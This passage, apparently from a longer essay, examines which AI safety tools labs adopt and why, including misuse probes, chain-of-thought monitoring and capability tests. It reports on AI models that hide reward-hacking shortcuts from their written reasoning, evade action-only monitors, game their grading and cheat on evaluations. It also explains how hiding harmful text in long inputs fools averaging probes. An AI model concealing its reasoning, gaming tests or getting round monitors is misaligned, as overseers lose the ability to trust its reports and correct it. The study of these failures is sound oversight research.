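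The best public account of probes in a commercial product is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has used the results to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

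Long inputs were the main difficulty. A basic probe gives every token a score and takes the average. Suppose ten tokens in a request each score 4 and the others score 0. In a request of 20 tokens, the average is 10 × 4 / 20 = 2. If a user hides the same ten tokens in a document of 2,000, the average drops to 0.02 and the probe will probably miss them. One of Kramár and colleagues' designs uses the highest score instead, which is 4 in both cases. (The full version adds up the highest scores from several scoring rules.)

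They also combined the two kinds of monitor, so that the probe classified the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones to a language model. When the probe sent on 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who kept adjusting their requests until one got through.

These probes are in routine use, and a high score can change what happens to a request. But they are meant to detect dangerous users, not models with the wrong aims. Prediction 1 could explain this, because a hacker who used Gemini to attack a hospital would bring Google trouble from customers, courts and governments at once. A technical explanation is equally good. Engineers can collect thousands of requests and label them harmful or harmless, but to train a probe for lying they would need reliable examples of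 a model lying. Nanda points out that researchers often can't tell whether a model lied or made a mistake.

Nanda also warned against reading too much into an earlier experiment in which probes detected harmful requests about 99.9% of the time. Few people had tried to fool a probe, so nobody knew how well probes would work against determined attacks. Nanda co-wrote Kramár and colleagues' paper, which means much of the public case for probes comes from people who helped develop them.

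### Reading a model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring takes little extra work for a similar reason. The model writes out its reasoning anyway, and both another model and managers can read it. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, interviewed 25 experts from labs, government, non-profits and universities. A summary posted by Taylor, the lead author, describes written reasoning as currently the most informative signal for monitoring and among the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers that they need to act.

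A probe score of 0.97 means little to an executive, but anyone can understand what a model writes about cheating on a test. This supports prediction 1, since the tool suits a reviewer with power over the release. The experiments on explanations showed that text can be persuasive without accurately describing what the model did, and this tool carries the same risk.

Google has published an example of how the text can become less accurate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any product.

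Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise in shortcuts was real, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it took silently rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a great improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

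The penalty made the written record look better while the conduct it was supposed to reveal got worse, which resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measured and unmeasured tasks. A lab that wanted to show reviewers clean reasoning could produce the same effect on purpose, though nothing suggests that Google was trying to. Google's publication of the accident is some evidence against prediction 4, though this fault was also not in a product.

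Written reasoning is becoming less reliable even without such accidents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

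AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and more often get past a monitor that sees only their actions. Researchers instructed the models to do these things, so the tests do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The decline makes it possible to test the predictions against each other, because chain-of-thought monitoring has so far been both informative and persuasive. If labs keep presenting the monitoring to reviewers after it has stopped catching much, its persuasiveness will better explain why they use it.

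### Tests that changed a release

Capability tests have clearly affected how Anthropic releases its models. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one model. Because the model's skill in areas such as cybersecurity could do serious damage, the public version, Fable 5, passes requests on certain topics to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards.

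Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions shows how test results influenced the safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company kept the biological safeguards it had used in June. Because the model had become better at cyberattacks, Anthropic widened the safety margin in its cyber safeguards, knowing that they would block some harmless requests. It kept the two-version arrangement for the November release (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

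These results changed who could use which version, but they did not stop the launches. The arrangement also made commercial sense, because Anthropic could sell a powerful model to everyone without waiting for perfect safeguards. This case still meets the fourth degree of adoption, where a finding can change a decision.

Alignment results have had less visible effects. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, but it released the model. Google also released Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa report that this model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

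Cases in which a probe or another interpretability result delayed a launch are harder to find. Prediction 3 would lead us to expect this, since outsiders have trouble checking claims about a model's aims. But such cases would also be hard to find if the tests had found nothing bad enough to justify a delay. Labs also make many changes before anyone outside hears about a model, so a result that led to another month of training might leave no public trace.

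The form of the evidence does not fit prediction 2 very well. Anthropic's risk report argues about alignment through a chain of written claims, many ending in phrases such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One claim rests on experience with earlier models, another on how Anthropic trained the current ones, and another on its alignment assessment. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Readers need considerable expertise to assess such an argument. Anthropic may prefer this kind of argument to a single score, or may have found no score worth reporting.

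Even capability scores need expert judgement. A model can appear to have a skill because it exploited a flaw in the task, so someone has to read what it did before trusting the score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

### The tools side by side

The table compares the tools on the factors that the predictions depend on. The entries for cost and usefulness are rough judgements. The last column shows the furthest stage of adoption that labs have publicly reached with each tool.

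| Tool | Do reviewers ask for it? | Output | Cost | Use in development | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Yes, in the EU code and from government testers | Scores, with expert reading | Moderate to high | High | Changed safeguards and access |
| Behaviour tests | Increasingly, but with few fixed standards | Rates, examples and written argument | Moderate | Moderate | Reported to reviewers |
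| Probes for misuse | Reviewers want safeguards but seldom name probes | A score for each request | Very low | Low | Routine, and can change the handling of a request |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The EU code gives readable reasoning as an example | Text, or an alarm from a second model | Low to moderate | High, since it exposes shortcuts in training | Routine |
| Detailed reverse-engineering | Rarely | An expert's account | High in staff time | Indirect | Tried, mainly in research and audits |

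Demand from reviewers matches adoption only loosely. Capability tests are high in both demand and adoption, and reverse-engineering is low in both. But probes are in routine use although the rules seldom mention them, and behaviour tests are in more demand than probes but have less visible effect. Even reviewers with preferences often lack the power to enforce them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI says it wants to help develop standards and is not seeking to impose requirements on labs.

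Cost and usefulness match adoption better, which favours prediction 5. But prediction 5 cannot easily explain the finding in *Loss of Oversight* that labs could probably have prevented some past failures of oversight with techniques that already existed. If cheap and useful tools spread by themselves, labs should have been using those techniques. The eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers was a failure of this kind.

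### What lab staff say about their reasons

Interviews with the people who choose these tools could help explain the pattern, but the available ones barely address it. Taylor and colleagues asked their 25 experts, only some of whom worked at labs, how oversight might fail and what could preserve it. They did not set out to learn why a lab had picked one tool over another. METR's 2026 interviews at Anthropic were about the speed of the company's research.

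Nanda has explained one team's choices in unusual detail, including its mistakes, but did so as the head of that team and to audiences interested in AI safety. Someone who had to defend a tool to Google's lawyers or product managers might give different reasons. Bank staff told interviewers about winning over risk officers and compliance departments, and Lebovitz and colleagues spent months watching radiologists use their software. The public evidence on labs includes little like those interviews and even less like that observation.

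An observer inside a lab could learn things that aren't in any system card, such as why a team dropped a behaviour test. The test might have given confusing results, delayed a launch, or drawn an objection from a lawyer. In each case, the test would be missing from the system card.

### How far technical merit goes

A sceptic could explain most of the table without mentioning reviewers. Labs use probes because they need very little compute and are better than sparse autoencoders at finding known concepts. They monitor written reasoning because models produce it anyway. They run capability tests because they sell capability. Google DeepMind moved away from complete reverse-engineering because it had not worked.

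The dates do little to test this. Kramár and colleagues described their probes in January 2026, the month California's SB 53 took effect. Google may have been preparing for such laws, or it may have deployed the probes as soon as they were good enough.

Reviewers influence whether a lab publishes a test result more than whether it runs the test. Anthropic's own policy and the new laws call for documents like its risk report. Technical merit is a poor explanation for how much labs publish, because Anthropic could run every test in the report without publishing anything, and writing the report does little to improve the model.

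They may also influence how a lab adjusts a tool it would have used anyway. Every classifier that blocks dangerous requests has a threshold, and moving it to reduce false alarms lets more dangerous requests through. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. A customer notices a wrongful refusal immediately and can move to a competitor.

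By contrast, Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By then, a successful attack could have caused the company more trouble than annoyed customers could. Prediction 1 would attribute the change to the reviewers Anthropic had most reason to fear. But the model had also become more dangerous, so a lab that cared only about preventing harm would also have made its safeguards stricter.
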